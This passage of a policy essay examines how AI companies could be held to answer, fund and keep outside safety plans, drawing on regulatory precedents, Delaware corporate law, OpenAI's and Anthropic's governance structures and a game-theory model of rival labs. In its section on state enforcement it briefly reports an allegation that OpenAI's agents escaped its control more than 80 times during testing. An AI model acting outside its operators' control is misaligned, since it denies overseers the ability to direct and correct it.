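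The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents. Like the nuclear safety board, it can't order anyone to act. It grades each reply to its recommendations and publishes the grade, such as "Open—Acceptable Response" or "Closed—Unacceptable Action". It has long reported that, by its own count, recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, but how quickly they do so varies widely. After a 1969 collision in Connecticut, the agency began urging railways to install systems that stop a train automatically. Congress required such systems in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

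Company governance codes provide better evidence on the quality of the reasons. Under Britain's "comply or explain" system, a listed company may depart from a provision of the code if it tells shareholders why. *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, covers 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance increased, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that revealed little about their circumstances.

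A wider 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics Group, covered 270 listed companies in 18 countries. In more than 60% of the cases where a company departed from its national code, it gave no explanation or one too general or limited to be useful. Shareholders who dislike an explanation can vote against directors or sell their shares, but this was apparently not enough to get better explanations. Most readers of an alternative safety plan would have less influence than shareholders do.

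A well-explained refusal can be a good sign. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that British companies with genuine reasons for departing from the corporate governance code performed better than the rest, including companies that complied mechanically. The reasons may not have caused the better performance, since good managers may also write better explanations. Even so, pushing AI companies to accept as many lines of the plan as possible would be a mistake.

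### Who signs, and by when

The chief executive should sign the answer to an alternative safety plan and name a manager for each accepted line. If a parent company or the directors have to approve the spending, they should sign as well. The Department of Energy's older *Interface Manual* required an acceptance letter to name the responsible manager and the specific actions, so that the safety board could judge whether those actions would meet the recommendation. It also warned officials that the board would treat a plain "accepted" as unconditional. The same convention would suit an AI plan. Unless the company states a change, "accepted" would cover the whole line, including its trigger and deadline.

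Forty-five days to reply seems reasonable for an established leader, and sixty for a new one, with one thirty-day extension. The author should send a draft beforehand so that the company can correct errors. But the American timetable is too slow for a model release. A ninety-day reply to a plan for GPT-6 Astra could have come after OpenAI had released Sol and Luna as well. For a supplement about a particular model, the company should answer within ten days or before the release, whichever comes first. If the author and the company's own head of safety agree that a danger is urgent, the decision could go straight to the directors, as an emergency recommendation goes to the President.

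The American procedure has no rule for a Secretary who does not answer, and Granholm faced no consequences for taking 99 days instead of 30. An AI version should record a missed deadline as "rejected without reasons" on a public register and send the unanswered lines to the directors. If a late answer arrives, the register should keep that entry and show the number of days beside it. This is better than treating silence as acceptance, which would make the company owe large sums for measures nobody there had examined and give authors a reason to send plans when the company would struggle to answer.

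The duty to respond should belong to the office, so that a company can't escape it by changing its chief executive. A new chief executive would answer every open line in the plans addressed to a predecessor, and confirm or withdraw every accepted but unfinished line. Rejected lines would come back only if the author reaffirmed them, as the safety board did with Granholm. To keep the backlog small, only the latest version of each plan would count, and only if it was less than eighteen months old.

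The sixty days should start when a permanent chief executive takes over. OpenAI's two interim chief executives in November 2023 each served only a few days, too short a time to give a plan a sensible answer. But a company could leave an interim chief executive in place for a year, so the directors should answer the plan if the post is still unfilled after 120 days.

An acquirer would have the same sixty days, starting when the purchase is completed. The chief executive may not change when one model team hands over to another, so the company would have to reconsider the lines it had rejected for lack of time when work starts on the next model. A new government should answer only the lines that would need a law or regulation.

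### What counts as a reason

The *Interface Manual* required a rejection to identify substantive differences with the recommendation. The safety board could accept a rejection if the department gave sound reasons and described another way of protecting the public. Both requirements translate easily:

| If the company answers | It must also give |
|---|---|
| "Too expensive" | Its own estimate, or the costing body's confirmation that the author's figure is too low |
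| "It would not work" | Test results, or a specific fault in the author's reasoning |
| "We already do this" | The existing measure, the person responsible, the completion date, and evidence that it meets the line |
| "We prefer another method" | The other method, written as a budget line with the same six parts |
| "Not within our control" | The name of whoever does control it |
| "Under review" | The date of a decision. Without one, the register shows the line as unanswered |

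Some reasons would reveal a weakness in a safeguard or a commercial secret. The company could give those reasons in confidence to the costing body, which would publish only the category of each reason and whether it had seen evidence.

Stock phrases are easy to catch if somebody looks for them. One check is whether the reason for rejecting one line would fit a different line unchanged. If it would, it doesn't explain why the company rejected that particular line. Another check is to count the different reasons the company gave. The department's 2020 answer had two main reasons for eight rejections. A company can now ask a language model to word eight empty reasons in eight different ways, so readers should check each reason for a number, date, name or test result specific to that line.

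The plan's author will want to grade the company's answers, as the transport safety board does. Because the author is not neutral, the register should print each grade next to the company's full answer.

### Twelve lines out of twenty

Suppose an alternative safety plan has 20 lines and costs $500 million. A new chief executive accepts 12 lines that cost $100 million and rejects eight that cost $400 million. The company can announce that it has accepted 60% of the plan, although the accepted lines make up only 20% of the cost.

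The accepted lines cost about $8 million each on average, and the rejected ones $50 million. If the chief executive had chosen 12 lines at random, they would have cost about $300 million in total, on average. A gap that wide suggests that the chief executive decided most of the lines on price, whatever reasons the company gave.

Some of the accepted lines may also change nothing. Suppose the company later shows its own budget to the costing body, which finds that the company had already planned four of the 12. The author, working from outside the company, had priced those four at $30 million. They belong in the baseline, so they should be removed from both the accepted lines and the total. A year later, the company has finished five of the other eight, at a cost of $40 million.

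| | Lines | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, as announced | 12 of 20 (60%) | $100m of $500m (20%) |
| Accepted, without what the company already planned | 8 of 16 (50%) | $70m of $470m (15%) |
| Finished after a year | 5 of 16 (31%) | $40m of $470m (9%) |

The register should show all three rows and count a partial acceptance as a fraction. If a line asks for three weeks of outside testing and the company agrees to one, counting a third of the line as accepted is fairer than counting all of it. The register should not give the company's answer an overall label, because Brouillette's "partial acceptance" did not show that he had rejected eight of 11 items.

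But cost is a poor measure of importance. A rule that lets outside testers speak to the directors might cost almost nothing and prevent more harm than a $50 million test. A chief executive who starts with the cheapest worthwhile measures is behaving sensibly. An author could also make a company look stubborn by adding a few very expensive lines that the author expects it to refuse. To limit both problems, the author should mark the five most important lines before the company answers, and the register should show the answers to those lines separately.

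It takes longer to detect that a company has accepted a line but not carried it out. The company should publish an implementation plan within 30 days of its answer, and the author should compare it with the original lines. If a line requires a repair within 30 days and the implementation plan includes only a study of repairs, the author can declare the line rejected in practice and require a new answer, as the safety board did over Pantex. The author should watch for the words "evaluate", "consider" and "explore" in the plan. After that, delivery should be measured by the number of commitments completed on time, using the evidence that each line specifies.

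Completing every commitment is not always necessary. Fletcher reports that the safety board closed a 2000 recommendation on hazardous nuclear materials with 47 of 50 commitments complete, because it judged that the department had dealt with the underlying concerns. The count alone can't show whether the missing three mattered. Even with a good register, compelling a company to keep its commitments depends on law, contracts and reserved money.

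### Too many plans

Companies will object that critics could flood them with plans. A language model can draft a 20-line plan in minutes, but only people who know the tests, the contracts and the release schedule can answer it properly. If fifty groups each sent a 20-line plan and each line took two working days to answer, the company would need about nine people for a year. A large developer could afford the salaries, but the safety staff are best placed to answer, and they would have less time for testing. A company could also use the volume as an excuse to send everyone the same paragraph.

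The American nuclear procedure avoids this problem by giving the right only to the safety board, which has used it about twice a year on average. For less serious matters, the board has less demanding tools, such as letters. According to GAO, it sent 20 letters on safety issues in the 2024 financial year, ten of which required a report or briefing from the department. An AI critic could likewise begin with a question and write a budget line only if the answer was unsatisfactory.

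Several filters could reduce the number of plans from outside authors:

- **A costing check.** The company answers only plans that the independent costing body has checked. A line without a trigger, an owner or a deadline would fail at once.
- **A fixed number of places.** Four plans a year with 20 lines each would take about 160 working days to answer, at two days a line.
- **Public support.** The British government responds to petitions on parliament's website that attract 10,000 signatures. This is simple, but a popular call for a ban would beat a technical measure on monitoring.
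- **Merging.** If several plans contain the same measure, the company answers it once.
- **A bar on repetition.** A rejected line can return only with new evidence, a new cost or a new leader.

The costing check and the fixed number of places look most useful together, with merging to save effort. They favour established organisations that can pay for a costing, so one of the four places should go to an author who has not had a place before.

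The company must not choose which plans get through, or it will choose the gentlest. But if one outside body chooses, the process stops when that body can't act, as has happened with the nuclear safety board. The board has five seats and needs three members to issue a recommendation. GAO found only two seats filled in August 2025, and the most recent recommendation dated from January 2024. By the following August one member was left, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaign text that blames both parties for leaving seats empty. The board therefore can't issue new recommendations, though the Secretary is still legally required to answer them.

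At least two separate bodies should therefore be able to admit plans, and if one stops working, the other should be able to use its places. Authors also need enough information to write lines worth answering. The law promises the nuclear safety board "prompt and unfettered access", and the department reports that it supplied more than 3,000 documents in the 2025 financial year. Yet Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that it could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. An AI company could similarly withhold its test schedule from a critic, then reject the critic's line as too vague.

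## What law, contracts and reserved money can make a successor keep

Under a duty to answer, a new chief executive can withdraw a measure that a predecessor accepted, but must give written reasons. Some measures lose most of their value if a successor can withdraw them. For example, a testing firm will not hire thirty specialists based on a three-year promise that the next chief executive may drop within a month.

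### Why a company might want to tie its own hands

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government announces that it will never build dams, hoping that nobody will build houses there. But people expect that once enough houses are standing, any sensible government will protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. Its aims have not changed, but its best policy has, because the houses are now there. Economists call this time inconsistency.

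Suppose an AI company promises in January to delay its autumn model by four weeks if outside testers find a serious fault. The chance of such a fault is 50%, and the delay would cost $150 million, as in the invented plan. Because of the promise, cautious customers such as hospitals sign contracts that bring in $200 million of profit. In January the promise is worth $200 million − (50% × $150 million) = $125 million to the company.

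In September the testers find a fault. The hospitals have already signed, so keeping the promise would cost the company $150 million and earn it nothing more. If the hospitals foresee this in January, they won't sign, and the company will lose the $125 million it could have earned if they had believed its promise. A company that expects to ask for trust again has some reason to keep its word, but a new chief executive may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise.

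The argument against binding is that people learn things between January and September. If somebody invents a two-day test that finds the same faults, a four-week delay wastes most of the $150 million. Time inconsistency needs no new information, so in theory it is easy to distinguish from a justified change of plan, but a company that drops a promise can nearly always point to something new. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause, which could be seen as either a response to changed circumstances or the abandonment of a promise that had become expensive.

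### Governments

A new government with a majority in the legislature is the hardest successor to bind. American courts hold that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", a rule that Posner and Vermeule (2002) reject in *Legislative Entrenchment*. The rule forbids entrenchment, meaning a statute or legislative rule that limits what a later legislature can do about the same subject. If Congress required tests of AI models and a two-thirds vote to repeal that requirement, the next Congress could repeal both the testing requirement and the two-thirds rule by a simple majority.

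Posner and Vermeule argue that the Constitution doesn't require the rule that a legislature can't bind its successors, and that legislatures already constrain their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money that somebody later has to repay. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport made the main opposing argument in 1995, in a passage that Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes. They argued that a statute that stopped a later legislature from acting would work like a clause in the Constitution, but Article V allows amendments only by a special procedure, which normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is a reply to Posner and Vermeule, and the courts have kept the rule.

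A large debt can constrain a government more than most statutes do, as Posner and Vermeule argue. But the next Congress can still choose how to repay a debt, whereas an entrenched AI law could keep requiring a particular test after models had learned to recognise it.

A supermajority clause achieves little unless a higher law protects it, as events in Britain's Parliament showed in 2019. An act of 2011 normally allowed an early election only if two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons voted for one. Prime Minister Boris Johnson failed three times to get that many votes. His government then introduced a short bill that set an election date and needed only a simple majority, and the country voted within seven weeks.

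Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment of this kind from functional entrenchment, in which a government makes its policy hard to undo but doesn't forbid undoing it. One method is to move a decision from the legislature to a court, an agency or an international body. A government that wanted its AI testing rules to last would probably do better to create an agency with experienced staff than to write "no repeal" into the act. Even then, a successor can change the agency's purpose, as Britain and the United States did with their AI safety institutes.

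A government can also make it expensive for its successor to reverse a policy. In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count goodwill, an accounting item, towards their required capital. Congress ended the arrangement in 1989, and some of the buyers collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. Congress could still change the law, but the taxpayer had to compensate the banks. A government that signed a five-year contract with an AI testing organisation would similarly leave its successor free to cancel but obliged to pay compensation.

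None of this contradicts Sweden's experience with inherited budgets, because there a parliament was binding the cabinet and not a later parliament.

### Boards under Delaware law

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board of directors in charge of a company unless that law or the company's charter provides otherwise. An outgoing board therefore can't take powers away from its successor just by passing a resolution.

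*Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998) is the leading case. Quickturn was resisting a takeover by Mentor Graphics and had a "poison pill", a device that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board cancels it. Mentor planned to get new directors elected who would cancel it. The existing directors responded with a rule that no newly elected board could cancel the pill for six months if that would help a bidder who had backed its election. Delaware's Supreme Court struck the rule down because it stopped new directors from exercising their full powers over a fundamental matter, a limit that only the company's charter could impose.

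If OpenAI's directors resolved that no future board could shorten outside testing before 2029, a court would probably find that the resolution did not bind later boards. A rule in the charter would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

The Moelis litigation tested whether a separate contract could limit a board's power as a charter can. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement giving its founder, Ken Moelis, what Mondaq describes as sweeping approval rights over most company decisions. A firefighters' pension fund sued nine years later. In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held the rights void because section 141(a) of the state's corporation law permits such limits in a charter but not in a private agreement.

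Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. The new section 122(18) lets a company promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take certain actions without consent. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that the promise has to be one the charter could lawfully contain, and that it can't break Delaware's other mandatory rules. Directors also keep their ordinary duties of loyalty and care, so they could still be sued over how they use or obey the agreement.

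Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). It held that the fund had sued too late and did not decide whether the founder's rights had been lawful. The new section 122(18) did not affect the outcome because it does not apply to cases that were already pending (Cooley, 2026). *Quickturn* therefore still limits what a board can do by itself, while section 122(18) gives the board a way to make lasting promises to stockholders.

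A safety organisation could in principle use this section of the law by buying a share in the company. In return for something of value, the company would agree not to shorten its outside testing without the organisation's consent. This would be unusual, because the legislature wrote the law with founders and investors in mind.

| Where the promise is | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
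| Board resolution or safety framework | The next board, or the managers | Usually nobody, unless a law such as SB 53 applies |
| Commercial contract | Both parties together | The other party, usually for damages |
| Stockholder agreement | Both parties together | The stockholder who signed it |
| Charter | The board and a stockholder vote, plus any class of shares with a veto | Stockholders |

Commercial contracts are the easiest to arrange, but a successor can often afford to break them. If the company breaks a $5 million contract with a testing firm, the firm can claim roughly its lost profit from the work, which is far less than the $150 million the company might save by skipping the four-week delay. Writing a much larger fixed penalty into the contract may not help, because American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the other party's loss.

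### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI made stronger promises in October 2025 because it wanted to reorganise. It had begun as a nonprofit and planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out these commitments.

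Under both, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds.

The memorandum puts the mission-only rule in the company's charter, citing section 141(a), so it does not have the defect that invalidated Quickturn's resolution. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee its effective right of approval over safety decisions. A new OpenAI chief executive acting alone could not lawfully cancel the rule or the contract.

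The nonprofit's directors could undo more, because the memorandum lets them give up the special class of shares on which the nonprofit's right to appoint the company's board depends. They must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in the special shares' rights. They must also give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. These notices give the state time to investigate or go to court, but the memorandum does not give it a veto. The memorandum also lets the state hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the changes covered by the 21-day rule, which few critics of AI companies can do.

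The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree in writing, so OpenAI's next leaders can't withdraw from it by themselves. But a future attorney general who is friendlier to the company could agree to release it. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask for changes if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are everyone on Earth, but that does not give any individual a right to enforce the promises.

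The first year's evidence is mixed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He reported no resistance. But the coalition found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has dedicated staff. OpenAI also has not published its definition of "safety and security", the phrase that determines when the committee's powers apply. An accepted line in an alternative safety plan would need a tighter definition.

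OpenAI also kept its promise to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It had a year to do so, and Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met the requirement about six weeks early, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard critical of the company. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so if the two boards disagreed about a release, most of the nonprofit's directors would belong to both.

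Both states have since used their general powers. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served the company with an investigative subpoena. California sued on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company, and relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material.

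Those laws apply to any business in California, so the state could probably have sued OpenAI without the 2025 agreement. The allegation about the subpoenas suggests that even a state attorney general may struggle to find out whether the company has kept its word, which is a risk for any plan that relies on a public official to enforce it.

Making a promise legally binding can also lead a company to write two versions of it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's main safety framework. The main framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability and to work with outside testers. The newer one omits the first commitment and weakens the second to a statement that the company "may" seek outside input. If that reading is right, OpenAI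 faces legal penalties for breaking the weaker document and mostly embarrassment for breaking the stronger one. Anyone writing an alternative plan should therefore ask which document the commitments OpenAI accepts will go into.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's structure mainly determines who will make future decisions, without fixing what they decide. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing to sell shares to the public, describes three special classes of stock that carry no claim on profits.

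The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a single Class T share that generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Employees other than the founders will hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. An earlier report, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

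Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

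It is less clear how secure the trust is. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Before the filing, the pseudonymous writer loops studied the existing charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) and found no way for other stockholders to override the trust without its consent. loops concluded that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement, which was unpublished. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

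Anthropic has said that the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. When the company filed, one of the five seats was empty. The four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety one.

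| Arrangement | Who could change it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety | The company's board and stockholders, by amending the charter | Mainly the two attorneys general |
| OpenAI's committee and its power to halt releases | The nonprofit's board, after telling California | The nonprofit and the two attorneys general |
| The nonprofit's right to appoint OpenAI's directors | The nonprofit's board, with 21 days' notice to California | The nonprofit and the two attorneys general |
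| The trust's right to elect most of Anthropic's board | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The trustees |
| The founders' 50.1% vote at Anthropic | It lapses when too few founders remain | The founders |

Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, the stockholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A well-funded critic could buy enough shares to sue, but a court would be reluctant to second-guess how informed and disinterested directors had balanced these interests.

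None of this commits Anthropic to any particular test. An author who wants an accepted line to outlast the chief executive should ask the board to adopt it too. The author should also send a copy to the trustees, because they elect most of the directors who could later drop it.

### When somebody buys the model

In a merger under Delaware law, the surviving company takes on the debts and duties of the one that disappears, so a testing contract continues. A company that buys only selected assets usually takes on only the obligations it agrees to accept. It could therefore acquire a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) without taking on the seller's safety promises.

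People and technology can move to another company without the rest of the business. In 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and licensed its technology but did not buy the company, which later filed for bankruptcy. In October 2026 Delaware and other states asked the bankruptcy court to protect children who use the service, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). Promises are especially fragile in bankruptcy, because the court can often sell assets free of earlier claims.

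Customers' personal data is a partial exception. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' details, then tried to sell them when it failed in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Under a 2005 change to bankruptcy law, if a sale would break a company's published privacy policy, the court must consider whether the sale is justified and appoint an ombudsman to advise it. A similar rule could require a hearing before an AI model is sold without its published safety commitments.

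Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, a buyer who received a developer's full rights in a frontier model would become the responsible developer. But the amended act closely follows SB 53, so that clause may not apply. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. If somebody buys the whole company, its duties come with it. Somebody who buys only the weights might fall outside the definition, at least until they train the model further.

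Company documents can partly fill this gap. OpenAI's nonprofit has to approve any sale of the company's material assets taken as a whole. According to loops, Anthropic has to notify its trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. An alternative safety plan could require the seller to transfer the model only to a buyer who agrees in writing to take on the plan's unfinished measures and to let the plan's signatory enforce them. A buyer taking on $440 million of measures would presumably offer less for the model, so the seller's stockholders would have a reason to oppose this requirement.

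### Nuclear funds and bank plans

Nuclear operators and large banks both have to plan for a time when someone else may be in charge, but American law leaves their successors with very different amounts of freedom.

A company that runs a nuclear reactor in the United States has to show that it will have the money to dismantle it safely. It usually pays into a trust outside its own control, which can spend the money only on decommissioning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum. For a pressurised-water reactor with a heat output of *P* megawatts, between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum in millions of 1986 dollars is:

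**75 + 0.0088 × P**

For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, the starting figure is $101.4 million. The operator then multiplies this by a cost index weighted 65% for labour, 13% for energy and 22% for waste burial. If labour costs had tripled since 1986, energy costs had doubled and burial costs had risen tenfold, the multiplier would be 4.41 and the minimum about $447 million. The operator has to report on the fund at least every two years and make up any shortfall.

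Whoever takes over the licence also takes over the duty to clean up, and the commission must consent to the transfer. In 2021 Entergy transferred the closed Indian Point plant near New York City to Holtec, a company that dismantles reactors. Holtec had not run the reactors, but it became responsible for the cleanup and received a trust of about $2.4 billion to pay for it. New York State had challenged the transfer and obtained a promise that Holtec would keep at least $400 million in the trust for ten years.

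The formula can underestimate costs, so a successor can inherit a fund that meets every rule but is too small. In 2012 the GAO compared the formula with detailed estimates for 12 reactors and found that for five of them it covered only 57% to 76% of the expected cost.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest American banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could be wound up in an orderly way if they failed. But the act says that a plan does not bind a bankruptcy court or a receiver, the official who takes over a failed company. Congress left courts and receivers free to depart from the plans because nobody can predict how a bank will fail. Swiss authorities had a plan ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but they arranged for UBS to buy the bank instead.

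Living wills have more effect on the bank that writes them. If a bank does not fix a plan that regulators find inadequate, they can require it to hold more capital, limit its growth and eventually order it to sell businesses. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. Wells Fargo failed to correct its plan in time, and in December regulators barred it from setting up new foreign banks or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions the following April.

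| | Nuclear decommissioning | Bank resolution plan |
|---|---|---|
| Money | In a separate trust | Not in the plan, though other rules make the largest banks hold capital and debt to absorb losses |
| Effect on the successor | The duty and the fund pass to the new licence holder | A court or receiver can ignore the plan |
| Effect on the author | Must top up the fund | Must fix an inadequate plan or face restrictions |

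The nuclear system can be strict because the task is predictable. Every reactor closes eventually, and the radioactive material stays until somebody removes it. Most AI safety measures are more like a bank's plan, since the next model may be dangerous in a way nobody has foreseen. So it makes sense to reserve money for a broad purpose, such as outside testing, and let the successor and the testers choose the tests.

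### What reserved money could do in AI

The lower total for the invented plan was $440 million. A trustee could hold the $40 million for staff in cash, and the company could prepay a cloud provider for $250 million of computing time that only safety researchers may use. A successor could still refuse the measures, but could not object that they were too expensive, because the company could not get the money back. Any unused money should go to independent testers, since a successor who could recover it would have a reason to refuse.

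The other $150 million is the cost of delaying the release. Reserved money can't make a successor delay, but the company could leave a deposit with a trustee and forfeit it if it released the model early. The deposit should match the plan's higher estimate of the delay's cost, $345 million, which assumes that customers never return after a delay. With a deposit of only $150 million, a chief executive who believed that estimate would release the model early, lose the deposit and still come out $195 million ahead. If the company keeps its word, it loses only what the deposit could have earned elsewhere, about $9 million over six months at 5%. Lawyers would have to draft the agreement carefully so that a court did not treat the forfeiture as an unenforceable penalty.

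A licence would add a regulator who could stop the business from continuing or changing hands. American AI developers don't need a licence to train or release a model. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's need for two state attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, which gave those states a strong bargaining position for about a year. But that was a single decision, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its power over an operator until the clean-up is finished.

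### Expiry dates, supermajorities and exits

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. It also means that a successor must act to keep the measure rather than to end it. Many rules stay in force through renewals long after their original deadline. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but renewals kept two of them in force until March 2020.

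A supermajority rule lets a successor change a promise, but only with wide support. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, explains that such rules give people something stable to rely on but frustrate the current majority. They can also fail just when a majority most wants to escape them. Germany's constitution limits government borrowing, and changing that limit takes a two-thirds vote in parliament. After the election of February 2025, the parties that wanted to borrow more for defence knew their opponents would hold over a third of the new parliament. They recalled the old parliament, which changed the limit with 23 votes to spare before the new members took their seats.

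A supermajority requirement binds a company more reliably than it binds an ordinary legislature, because a higher law protects the company's requirement. If a Delaware charter requires two-thirds of stockholder votes for some action, removing that requirement also takes two-thirds. If Anthropic's charter had such a requirement, the founders' 50.1% would not be enough to remove it. They would need another 16.6 percentage points, some of which would come from their own ordinary shares.

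Suppose the January promise to the hospitals lets the company skip the four-week delay if a quick new test makes it unnecessary, and there is a 20% chance of that happening by September. This exit lowers the company's expected cost from $75 million to $60 million and raises the value of the promise from $125 million to $140 million. But if the company decides whether the new test is good enough, the hospitals may stop believing the promise, which would then be worth nothing. The exit adds at most $15 million and puts $125 million at risk, so somebody outside the company should decide when it applies.

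A line in an alternative safety plan that names a particular test or threshold could bind the company for six to twelve months. Funding and access for outside testers could bind it for three years, because both remain useful when the tests change, and because testers need time to recruit people. During those periods, the company could drop a measure only if two-thirds of its directors agreed and an independent evaluator confirmed that new evidence had made the measure unnecessary. A successor who decided only that a measure cost too much would have to wait for it to expire.

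## Whether a plan can hold when competitors do not follow it

A plan can be carefully costed, signed and backed by money held in trust, and still bind only one company. If that company delays its next model for four weeks and a less careful rival doesn't, customers may move to the rival, along with some researchers and investors. The rival's more dangerous model would then reach more people, and the careful company would have less money for safety research and less influence over government requirements. A company that accepts a costly plan when its rivals don't could therefore leave the world no safer, or even make it more dangerous.

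Some rivals look less careful. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Mistral replied that the index penalises open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But almost any developer can describe itself as the careful one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

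### Two companies and one plan

The invented plan from earlier shows when the objection holds. It costs a company $440 million, plus $195 million in lost profit if customers leave during the delay and don't come back. Suppose there are only two companies. If both delay, no customers leave. If only one delays, the other gains the $195 million.

Suppose also that a serious accident at either company would cost each of them $80 billion, because governments would restrict both. If both accept the plan, the chance of an accident falls by one percentage point, which is worth $800 million to each. If only one accepts, the chance stays the same, because the other company's model is as dangerous as before. The table shows each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

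| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | A +360, B +360 | A −635, B +195 |
| **A refuses** | A +195, B −635 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by accepting if B accepts (360 against 195) and by refusing if B refuses (0 against −635). The outcome is therefore stable when both companies accept or both refuse, but not when only one accepts. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company mainly needs to be sure that the other will accept.

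If accepting brings in enough business by itself, it is profitable whatever competitors do. Suppose hospitals and other cautious customers would add $700 million to the profit of any company that accepted. A's break-even point is $635 million, so it would gain $65 million by accepting alone, and the objection would fail.

The result gets worse if one company's safety measures also protect the other. Suppose each company's measures cut the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, whatever the other does. If only A accepts, the world is safer, but accepting still costs A $235 million overall. If B accepts too, A earns $360 million by accepting, but it would earn $595 million by refusing. Each company does better by refusing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint acceptance to joint refusal. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and exchanging assurances alone won't solve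 it.

The two halves of the objection are therefore in tension. Companies have a good reason to keep an agreement if acting alone achieves nothing, but if acting alone does help, each is more tempted to let the other pay.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

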